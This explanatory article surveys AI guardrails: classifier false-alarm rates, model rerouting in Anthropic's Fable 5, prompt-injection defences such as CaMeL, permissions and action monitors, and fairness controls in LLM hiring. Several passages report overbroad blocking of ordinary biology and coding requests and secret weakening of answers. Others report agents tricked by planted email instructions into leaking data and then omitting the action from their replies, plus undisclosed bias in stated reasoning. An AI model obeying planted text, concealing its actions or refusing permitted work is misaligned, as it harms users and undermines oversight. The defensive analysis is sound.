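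The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, in a "shadow deployment", which records a classifier's decisions without enforcing them. Anthropic presents it as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. The rebuilt 2025 design had already achieved most of that drop, and the final version refuses slightly more often than the cascade without a probe.

All these results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few people have an everyday reason to ask for detailed help with these, so a provider can be fairly cautious about what it allows without disrupting most users. A classifier for fraud or harassment would need its own policy, examples and tests, and should not be expected to achieve the same rates.

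### A harder subject: cybersecurity

Requests for help with a cyberattack can resemble requests for help with defending a system, or even with ordinary programming. Google nevertheless uses probes to detect them in its Gemini models. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds, which relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high and uses a language model only for scores in between. The cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. It did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

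Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a more elaborate probe for an agent model from Reflection AI. It keeps a running memory of the conversation and has about 350,000 parameters. The researchers divided long agent sessions into single requests, actions and explanations, and labelled each one so that the probe would learn where the harm occurred. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages. At the same target false-alarm rate, Kimi K3, a general language model that read the policy in its prompt, caught 72.7%. The comparison favoured the probe somewhat, because the same labelling procedure had produced both its training examples and the test answers. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

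The same probe's false positive rate varied widely with the type of traffic. At one fixed threshold, it flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the main test, many of which involved security work, but 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A buyer who sees only one of these rates could misjudge the false positive rate on their own traffic by a factor of about ten.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had used successfully against the unmonitored model. The probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt. Even without adapting, it had at least one attack that escaped detection for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

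### Many false alarms for each harmful exchange

The earlier example assumed one forbidden request in 1,000, but serious misuse may be far rarer. Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier with a 95% detection rate catches 950 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, it also flags about 50,000 harmless exchanges. At a false positive rate of 2%, it flags about 2 million.

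| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | Innocent exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 950 | about 50,000 | about 1 in 54 |
| 2% | 950 | about 2 million | about 1 in 2,100 |

In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and q the share of exchanges that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

dq / (dq + f(1 − q))

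Better detection hardly changes this result. Perfect detection would catch 50 more harmful exchanges but leave the 50,000 false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, roughly a fiftieth of the lower rate in the table.

These numbers limit what a provider can reasonably do with a flag. At five minutes per flag, human review of 50,000 flags would take more than 4,000 hours, and review of 2 million would take about 167,000. Stopping a single reply may be acceptable even when most flags are wrong. But if each flag came from a different user, closing accounts after one flag would punish more than 50 innocent people for every guilty one.

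Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, and Anthropic has suggested investigating users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers. But a toxicologist may also trigger them every working day while doing legitimate work.

### Rerouting in Claude Fable 5

A provider can make false alarms less disruptive by giving the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, launched on June 9, 2026. When classifiers flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (the large-scale use of a model's answers to train a competitor), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the system told the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct flags, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%,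 because a session may contain many requests.

A bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the classifiers in more than 1,000 hours of early testing, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Many of the false alarms were intentional. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
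- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses), which they should also block for now.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, of which they block a large fraction as a safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging, which they should allow.

In biology the margin was even wider, and at launch the classifiers blocked almost all queries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered the switch the day after launch. Anthropic acknowledged many users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not easily tell whether they were measuring Fable 5 or its weaker substitute.

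On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

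In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology questions triggered about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. Users can now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results or symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but does not report a detection rate.

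Rerouting is easier to accept when users can see it. At launch, Fable 5 would also weaken its answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling users. Fortune (2026) reports a backlash within hours from researchers, developers and policy experts, who objected to the secrecy. Anthropic soon made this visible too. In a statement that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because attackers can probe it, whereas it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. It called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct, because users cannot report errors they don't notice.

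Users of the Fable models can now report wrong flags and turn off automatic switching. If they turn it off, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious. Some false alarms also cost users money, because Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, including those its biology classifier stops. It chose the categories with the lowest false positive rates for this charge, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

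## Protecting models and agents from planted instructions

The classifiers described so far mainly detect dangerous subjects, but a planted instruction doesn't have to mention one. "Forward this month's invoices" is an ordinary request to an email assistant, and it is an attack only if someone other than the user wrote it. A guardrail against prompt injection therefore has to account for where an instruction came from, or limit what the agent can do if it follows a planted one.

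### One stream of text

Suppose Amina asks her AI assistant to find the time of Thursday's meeting in her email and send it to her colleague Ben. The assistant finds two messages. One gives the time as 3 p.m. The other, from a stranger, contains a sentence asking AI assistants to forward the user's invoices to an outside address.

Both messages become part of the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions and Amina's request. Markers can show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned what they mean only from examples. If the model proposes forwarding the invoices, the software may forward them with Amina's permissions. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

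Websites have long had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. On a badly built site, an attacker can type text into a form and the database will run that text as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never runs the text as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the Centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models do not separate data from instructions and only predict the next token. Training and detection are attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program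 that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he describes language models as "inherently confusable".

This argument is about what anyone can guarantee, not how often attacks succeed. Developers have found several ways to lower the success rate.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source. Typically the developer's instructions come first and the user's second, while text in an email or web page does not count as an instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how fine-tuning can teach this ranking. In a training example based on Amina's inbox, the desired response would be to send Ben the time and ignore the stranger.

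The training needs a large and varied supply of attacks. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat, but that instructions hidden in material that agents process succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Because GPT-Red had helped to train the model, the 0.05% rate is weak evidence of how well Sol resists unfamiliar attackers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the later GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol but gives no rate.

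A deployer who can't retrain the model can make the source of text clearer to it, for example by marking or encoding outside text, or by repeating the user's task after it. These methods are cheap and easy to add to existing products. Like training, they rely on the model's learned behaviour and can't guarantee protection.

A defence can also lower the attack rate by making the agent do less. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared defences on AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents, and on a new set of tasks that change as the agent works. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, completed about 80% of AgentDojo tasks under attack but only 53.4% of the new ones, though it was still the best of the defences tested. Most of the defences added to GPT-4o had very low attack rates on the new tasks because they blocked too much, and GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with them than without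 them.

### Detecting planted text

A detector checks each email or web page for planted instructions before the agent acts on it, but a classifier trained on chat may do this badly. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that guard models trained on requests or replies often fail when the same harmful case appears in a record of an agent's actions. For every public guard model tested, confidence also differed from actual accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average in at least one unfamiliar format. An operator who uses those confidence scores to decide what to block and what to send for review would make many wrong decisions.

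Better training data can fix much of this weakness. Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 cases as requests, replies, conversations and agent records, and trained a small guard model on all of them. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, rose by an average of 45 points on a 100-point scale for unfamiliar formats.

Small detectors built specifically for prompt injection are fast, but many inspect at most 512 tokens at a time, far less than the model they protect can read, according to *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites detectors that caught most attacks but classified only 5% to 35% of harmless prompts correctly. Real email makes false alarms more common because it is full of legitimate instructions such as "please return the form by Friday".

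A probe can look for signs of a planted instruction in the model's internal state. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) cites research on eight models in which probes scored above 90% at ranking unfamiliar attacks above harmless text, where 50% is chance. It also warns that such a probe detects whether a model has been exposed to an attack, not whether it is obeying it. For example, an agent that summarises a security newsletter may read a quoted attack and ignore it, so blocking every exposure would stop the agent from doing harmless work.

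### Separating planning from reading

Another approach is to build the agent so that the part choosing the actions never sees outsiders' text. Simon Willison proposed using two models for this, and in 2025 researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed the idea into a system called CaMeL. One model, the planner, sees only the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program, which for Amina might look like this:

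```
messages = search_email("Thursday meeting")
time = reader("What time is the meeting?", messages)
send_email(to="Ben", text=time)
```

The program fixes the possible actions before either model opens an email. The second model, the reader, extracts the time but has no access to tools. It may read the stranger's sentence, but the program has no step that forwards invoices, and the reader can't add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

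The stranger can still tamper with the data. A false message could make the reader return the wrong time, and Ben would receive it. If the program took Ben's address from an email instead of Amina's contacts, a planted address could redirect the reply. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this record before every tool call. For example, a policy can forbid sending private data to anyone who doesn't have permission to read it.

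This protection can make the agent much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) uses AgentDojo to compare CaMeL with a permission system called Progent and with its own system, also called SecureClaw. In SecureClaw, the model still chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
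| CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | 195 of 629 (31%) |
| Progent | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 59 of 97 (61%) | 337 of 629 (54%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 of 629 (0.6%) | 59 of 97 (61%) | 356 of 629 (57%) |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed half as many ordinary tasks as the other two systems. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt both rival systems, so the size of the gap may differ in other tests.

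CaMeL fails some tasks partly because the planner has to write the program before reading any data. The planner needs advance information about the form of each tool's output, which Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add to the tool descriptions before CaMeL performed reasonably. Some requests don't suit the design at all. If Amina says "do whatever my accountant's email asks", the planner can't list the actions without reading the email. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than prompts or filters, because writing a program takes longer than choosing a single tool.

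More capable models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

They also found a gap in the protection when agents delegate work to each other. In one experiment, a coordinating agent had to get job applicants' details from a database agent and have a third agent send a summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, and the first two agents safely handled it as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user. The third agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

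Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, and to reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the remedy. Without CaMeL, the rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to 0.0% for GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks used in the test, and that a stronger, adaptive attacker might still succeed.

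### Permissions, confirmation and action monitors

A deployer can also limit the damage from a successful attack by giving the agent only the access its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. David C recommends a simple version in which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who writes to Amina has no right to read her invoices or send email from her account, so her assistant shouldn't be able to do either while it handles the stranger's message. Amina does need it to send one reply, so the deployer could allow only a single message to Ben.

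Browser agents often have much wider access. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that its agent clicks and types in the user's own browser, which makes it a more valuable target. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI advises users to give such agents specific instructions instead of broad access.

Software can also ask for confirmation before a risky action. According to *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026), ChatGPT may show users the data it is about to send to a third party and ask them to approve the transfer, or it may block the transfer. The user needs to see the actual recipient and content, because the model's own account may be misleading. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that make an agent take a harmful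 action and then leave it out of its final reply. A full log would show the action, but few users will read a long one.

Action monitors are guards that sit between an agent and its tools. They can apply fixed rules, which can block a precisely named action every time, or use a classifier, which makes mistakes. Anthropic's "auto mode", now the default in its programming tool Claude Code, uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous tool calls. It also runs probes on the results that tools return before the model acts on them, so an attack has to get past both checks.

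David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls as well. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, and a series of failed tool calls may reveal them before they succeed.

### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates for prompt injection in 2026 range from zero to more than half. Much of the difference comes from what each test allowed the attacker to do.

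| Test | What the attacker could do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition, 13 models (Dziemian and colleagues) | See the conversation, know the exact action to trigger, and retry after seeing the agent's response | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September (Anthropic) | Try up to 15 ready-made attacks that had worked on several models | 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1; 9.2% for the best model from another developer |
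| Coding, stronger automated attacker (Anthropic) | Train on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, then make 200 attempts at each | Fable 5.1: 56.87% of attempts without probes, 12.80% with them |
| Browser use (Anthropic) | Make ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, using attacks developed against an older model | Fable 5.1: 2.64% of attempts without safeguards, 0% with auto mode |

The security company Gray Swan held the competition with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack also had to meet conditions on the agent's final reply, usually that the reply showed no sign of the attack. Because real attackers know much less about their target than the participants did, Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a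 single turn.

The rates also count every draft a participant tried. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and about 13% of those succeeded. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

Gray Swan then turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which it updates as new attacks appear. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5, compared with 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, the figure for Opus 5 had risen to 4.8%. The version of the benchmark reported then had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the test had begun to include the fallback to older models. A buyer who relied on the July figure would have underestimated the risk from newer attacks.

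The fallback caused more problems in the coding test. As in Fable 5, classifiers in Fable 5.1 send suspected cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. When the stronger attacker faced Fable 5.1 without probes, about 64% of requests went to the older model. Attacks succeeded only on those requests, and never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The guardrail against cybersecurity misuse had therefore exposed users to planted instructions, and Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact. With probes, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the test much easier for the attacker than real conditions.

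The browser results look far better. In July, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 scenarios with auto mode on, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded when the model reasoned before answering. In September, no attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on either, but the testers had developed those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well auto mode would resist an attacker who studied it and adapted.

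### When the model is fooled anyway

David C advises assuming that an attacker can make the agent use any of its tools, and asking what the worst outcome would be. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

Developers of permission systems reply that a fooled model can do only limited harm if software outside it refuses the harmful action. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a permission layer by assuming that the model has already been fooled. The researchers insert the malicious tool call themselves, so the outcome depends mainly on the permissions. David C largely agrees, and prefers fixed limits on actions to attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

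Permissions work best when the harmful action differs clearly from the useful ones. In the competition, the two were deliberately similar. One planted instruction told an agent sorting email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent needs to mark messages and choose what to summarise, so removing those permissions would make it useless. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a planted instruction makes an agent that may send email hide sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL's record of where data came from can help here, because a policy can allow the agent to send email but forbid it to send certain data to certain recipients.

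George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune that an attacker could use an agent to extract emails, steal personal data or get at passwords. To leak data this way, the agent must read the attacker's text, have access to the data and have a way to send it out. A deployer can prevent the leak by removing any one of these, even if the model would obey the attacker. If Amina's assistant can write only to Ben, it can't send her invoices to a stranger. When an assistant can read strangers' email, search all her files and write to anyone, protecting her data depends on the model, a detector or Amina catching the attack in time.

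## Controls on unfair treatment

A deployer can stop an email assistant from leaking invoices by removing its permission to send them, but can rarely prevent unfair treatment so directly. A model that screens job applications has to be able to reject people, and unfairness appears only when someone compares its decisions, as in the earlier example of two identical applications.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, made this comparison on a large scale. They gave 14 models pairs of applicants for real American jobs, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, and in 953 of these it chose the applicant with the White name. Each answer was "yes" or "no", with no reasons given.

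A model's stated reasons may not reveal its bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan application that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected in one version and approved in another, although only a sentence about the applicant's religion had changed. When the model rejected the application, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern, but when it approved the application, it found that good credit outweighed them. Neither reply gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

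Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, observe that moderation filters can miss implicit bias. Controls on unfair treatment therefore usually change the model or its input, or measure its decisions across many cases.

### Measures of fairness and how they conflict

Gao and colleagues used counterfactual evaluation, changing only the applicant's name. Both versions have the same qualifications, so the tester doesn't need to know who would do the job well.

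The average result of such a test can hide many interview decisions that depended on the applicant's name. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 percentage points overall, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average.

Other measures compare real groups of applicants. Equal selection rates mean the model recommends the same share of each group. Equal error rates mean that a qualified applicant's chance of being recommended does not depend on their group, and neither does an unqualified applicant's. An employer may also want recommendations to be equally reliable for every group.

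These aims can conflict. Suppose a model flags applicants from groups A and B as suitable for interview. It flags 80% of qualified applicants (true positives) and 20% of unqualified ones (false positives) in each group, but half of group A is qualified, compared with a fifth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and flagged | 40 | 16 |
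| Unqualified and flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Share of applicants flagged | 50% | 32% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is right 80% of the time in group A and only 50% in group B. An employer who notices this has reason to trust the model's recommendations less for group B. The developer could make the flags equally reliable by cutting the false positive rate in group B to 5%. Unqualified applicants in group A would then be four times as likely to get an interview as those in group B.

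Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general. They studied scores that estimate a probability, such as the probability that a person is qualified, under three conditions. A given score should mean the same probability in each group, qualified people should have the same average score in each group, and so should unqualified people. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal shares of qualified people. Scores can come close to meeting all three only if one of these cases nearly holds. The result applies whether people or algorithms assign the scores.

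*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed a similar conflict in tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics of one such tool, COMPAS, complained that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Its defenders replied that a given score was equally accurate for both groups. The two sides were using different measures of fairness, and no redesign can satisfy both measures as long as the groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect.

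A fairness policy has to state which measure of fairness it uses before anyone can tell whether a guardrail enforces the policy, and mathematics does not determine which measure to choose.

### Why general-purpose models make this harder

A bank that builds a lending model from a table of data can at least delete the column for sex. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that nobody can do the equivalent with a language model, because ordinary text is full of names, pronouns, dialects and other clues to who people are. Deleting the clues also damages the text. For example, a story in which Alice had an easy time in South America because she grew up in Portugal makes little sense if Portugal is removed.

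They also argue that different uses need different kinds of fairness. Sex should not affect a loan decision but may be essential to a medical one, so removing it from the model would make some answers worse. *DART* (2026) describes models that answer incorrectly because they deny legitimate differences between groups. In 2024, Google's Gemini varied the race and gender of historical European and American soldiers and political figures in its images, even when the request specified a setting in which almost all of them had been men of European descent.

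Two models that are each fair in isolation may form an unfair system when combined. With many populations, uses and protected characteristics, there are soon more cases than any team can test.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically, and that new fairness frameworks might avoid some of these difficulties. Their conclusion concerns fairness across everything a general-purpose model might do. An employer who uses a model only to screen applications for one kind of job can define the applicants, choose a fairness measure and test the model against it. The provider can't do this for every customer, so the employer learns little from a general statement that a model is fair.

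### Balanced data and further training

The methods Ayyamperumal and Ge list for reducing bias include fine-tuning a model on synthetic examples that balance the groups, and giving it counterbalancing documents along with a request. They do not report how much either method reduces bias, so their list does not show which works better.

The evidence on training in general is mostly indirect. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6-point gap found in an earlier experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies. All 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

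Gao and colleagues suggest that training after the initial stage first overcorrected the bias and then moved closer to neutrality. The results fit this explanation, but the study included only one model from 2023 and didn't compare differently trained versions of a model. It also used short applicant profiles and a fixed prompt, so a model that passed could still behave differently in an employer's system.

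Training may also hide an association without removing it. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a pattern in the activations of three small open models that distinguishes experts from beginners. They then asked the models work-related questions and added statements such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income". These statements could shift the internal estimate of the user's competence, even when the complexity of the answers hardly changed. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the estimate was higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian ones.

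The researchers showed that this internal estimate can affect hiring recommendations. Gemma-2-2B normally recommended hiring 49.6% of applicants. The rate rose to 74.6% when the researchers strengthened the expert pattern and fell to 24.8% when they weakened it. An internal difference does harm only if it affects a decision, but a test that looks only at answers can't rule out that it will do so in another setting.

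### Telling the model not to discriminate

Customers who use a model over the internet usually can't retrain it, but they can add an instruction to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple hiring tests like those in earlier research, the instructions brought the gaps in how models treated candidates of different races and genders close to zero.

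They then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the anti-bias instructions still in place, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's company description made little difference.

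The effects of changing the prompt were hard to predict. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. (They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.) In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés according to the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

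Later work supports much of this. Arcuschin and colleagues used the same set of résumés and job descriptions with seven models. Their program proposed possible sources of bias, rewrote each application to strengthen or remove them, and looked for changed decisions that the model did not explain. It found undisclosed preferences for women or for candidates with Black-associated names in every model, mostly of about 3 to 5 percentage points. It also found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured candidates who spoke Spanish. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic shift, and note that whether a shift is inappropriate depends on the task. Spanish may well be relevant to some of the jobs.

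Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, with 12 pairs of male and female names. On a ten-point scale, the models rated the same résumé 0.16 points higher on average under a woman's name. Telling the models to ignore name and gender reduced the difference to 0.14, which was not a statistically significant change. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction, and another might have worked better.

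Removing the names worked much better, but partly because of how the test was designed. Without a name, the male and female versions of each résumé were identical, so the model had no basis for treating them differently. Real résumés contain other clues. When Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college's alumni network, several models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges.

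Removing names can also trigger another guardrail. When Hoffstedde and colleagues used a privacy filter that replaced each name with a placeholder for a private person, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests. An employer would have to fix those refusals before using the filter with that model.

### Editing the model's internal state

Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the activations that carry information about race and gender. For gender, their method works as follows:

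1. Run the model on short texts that differ in whether they describe a man or a woman, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction, u, along which the two groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b.
4. While the model reads an application, move every activation to the midpoint along that direction.

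If v is the original activation, the edited one is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v · u measures how far v lies along the direction. If texts about men average 3 on this measure and texts about women average 1, the midpoint is 2. An activation that measures 2.8 moves to 2, and so does one that measures 0.9. Later steps can then no longer use this direction to tell men from women. The researchers did the same for race and applied both edits in every layer of the model.

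In four open models, the edit usually brought gaps below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including in the realistic tests where instructions had failed. It also reduced the bias caused by college membership, although the researchers had found the directions using texts that stated or implied race and gender in simpler ways. On a broad test of knowledge, the edit lowered Mistral Small 24B's score by 0.10 points out of 100 and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.71.

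A related method has reduced another kind of bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared internal steering with fine-tuning and prompting on six models that treated African American English differently from standard English. Steering did best on every measure of bias in every model. On a measure based on the probabilities the models assigned to words, it reduced the bias by 7% to 21%, so most of that bias remained.

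Internal edits warrant caution. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to remove race from a model's activations, which cut bias by about half and worked poorly when the prompt changed. Anthis and colleagues cite research on older language systems, which concluded that removing a gender direction was "mostly hiding the bias rather than removing it". Karvonen and Marks measured decisions, which are what matter to applicants, but included only Black and White candidates and only men and women. Their tests typically lacked detailed job descriptions. Arcuschin and colleagues confirmed that similar biases occur but did not test the edit.

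A customer who reaches a closed model through its provider also can't edit its activations, so the provider would have to offer the edit as a feature. None of these hiring experiments tested a model released after April 2026, so a deployer of a newer model would need to repeat the tests with its own prompts and job descriptions.

### Auditing real decisions

An audit of outcomes compares the decisions that different groups received. It can reveal unfairness even when nobody thought to test for its cause. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. EU law classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, though the EU has delayed the duties that come with that classification.

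Small employers will find it hard to detect modest gaps. Suppose a company has 200 applicants in each of two groups and interviews about 30% of them. The margin of error on the difference between the two interview rates is about nine percentage points, so the company could easily miss a gap like the one in GPT-3.5-turbo. Gao and colleagues could measure that gap to within about 0.3 points because they had 24,024 matched pairs.

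Equal error rates are even harder to check, because an employer seldom learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. The auditor also needs to know or estimate each applicant's race or sex, and needs legal permission to use this sensitive data.

An audit finds a problem but doesn't correct it, and leaving the final decision to a person may not correct it either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated models that preferred some races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. The paper also cites earlier research that found vendors often didn't substantiate their claims about reducing bias. A buyer should therefore ask for the test results behind such a claim, preferably from tests that resemble its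 own hiring process.

### Guardrails that treat groups differently

A filter for hate speech or other harmful content can itself be unfair. It may wrongly block one group's ordinary speech more often than others', which makes the service harder for that group to use, or it may miss abuse aimed at a group, which leaves that group less protected.

In 2019, researchers found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Newer filters can show similar gaps. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters on image generators with five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts at a rate 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English than for standard English. Adding a comparable number of typing errors did not produce the same effect, so the filter was reacting to more than unfamiliar spelling. Indian English showed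 almost no gap.

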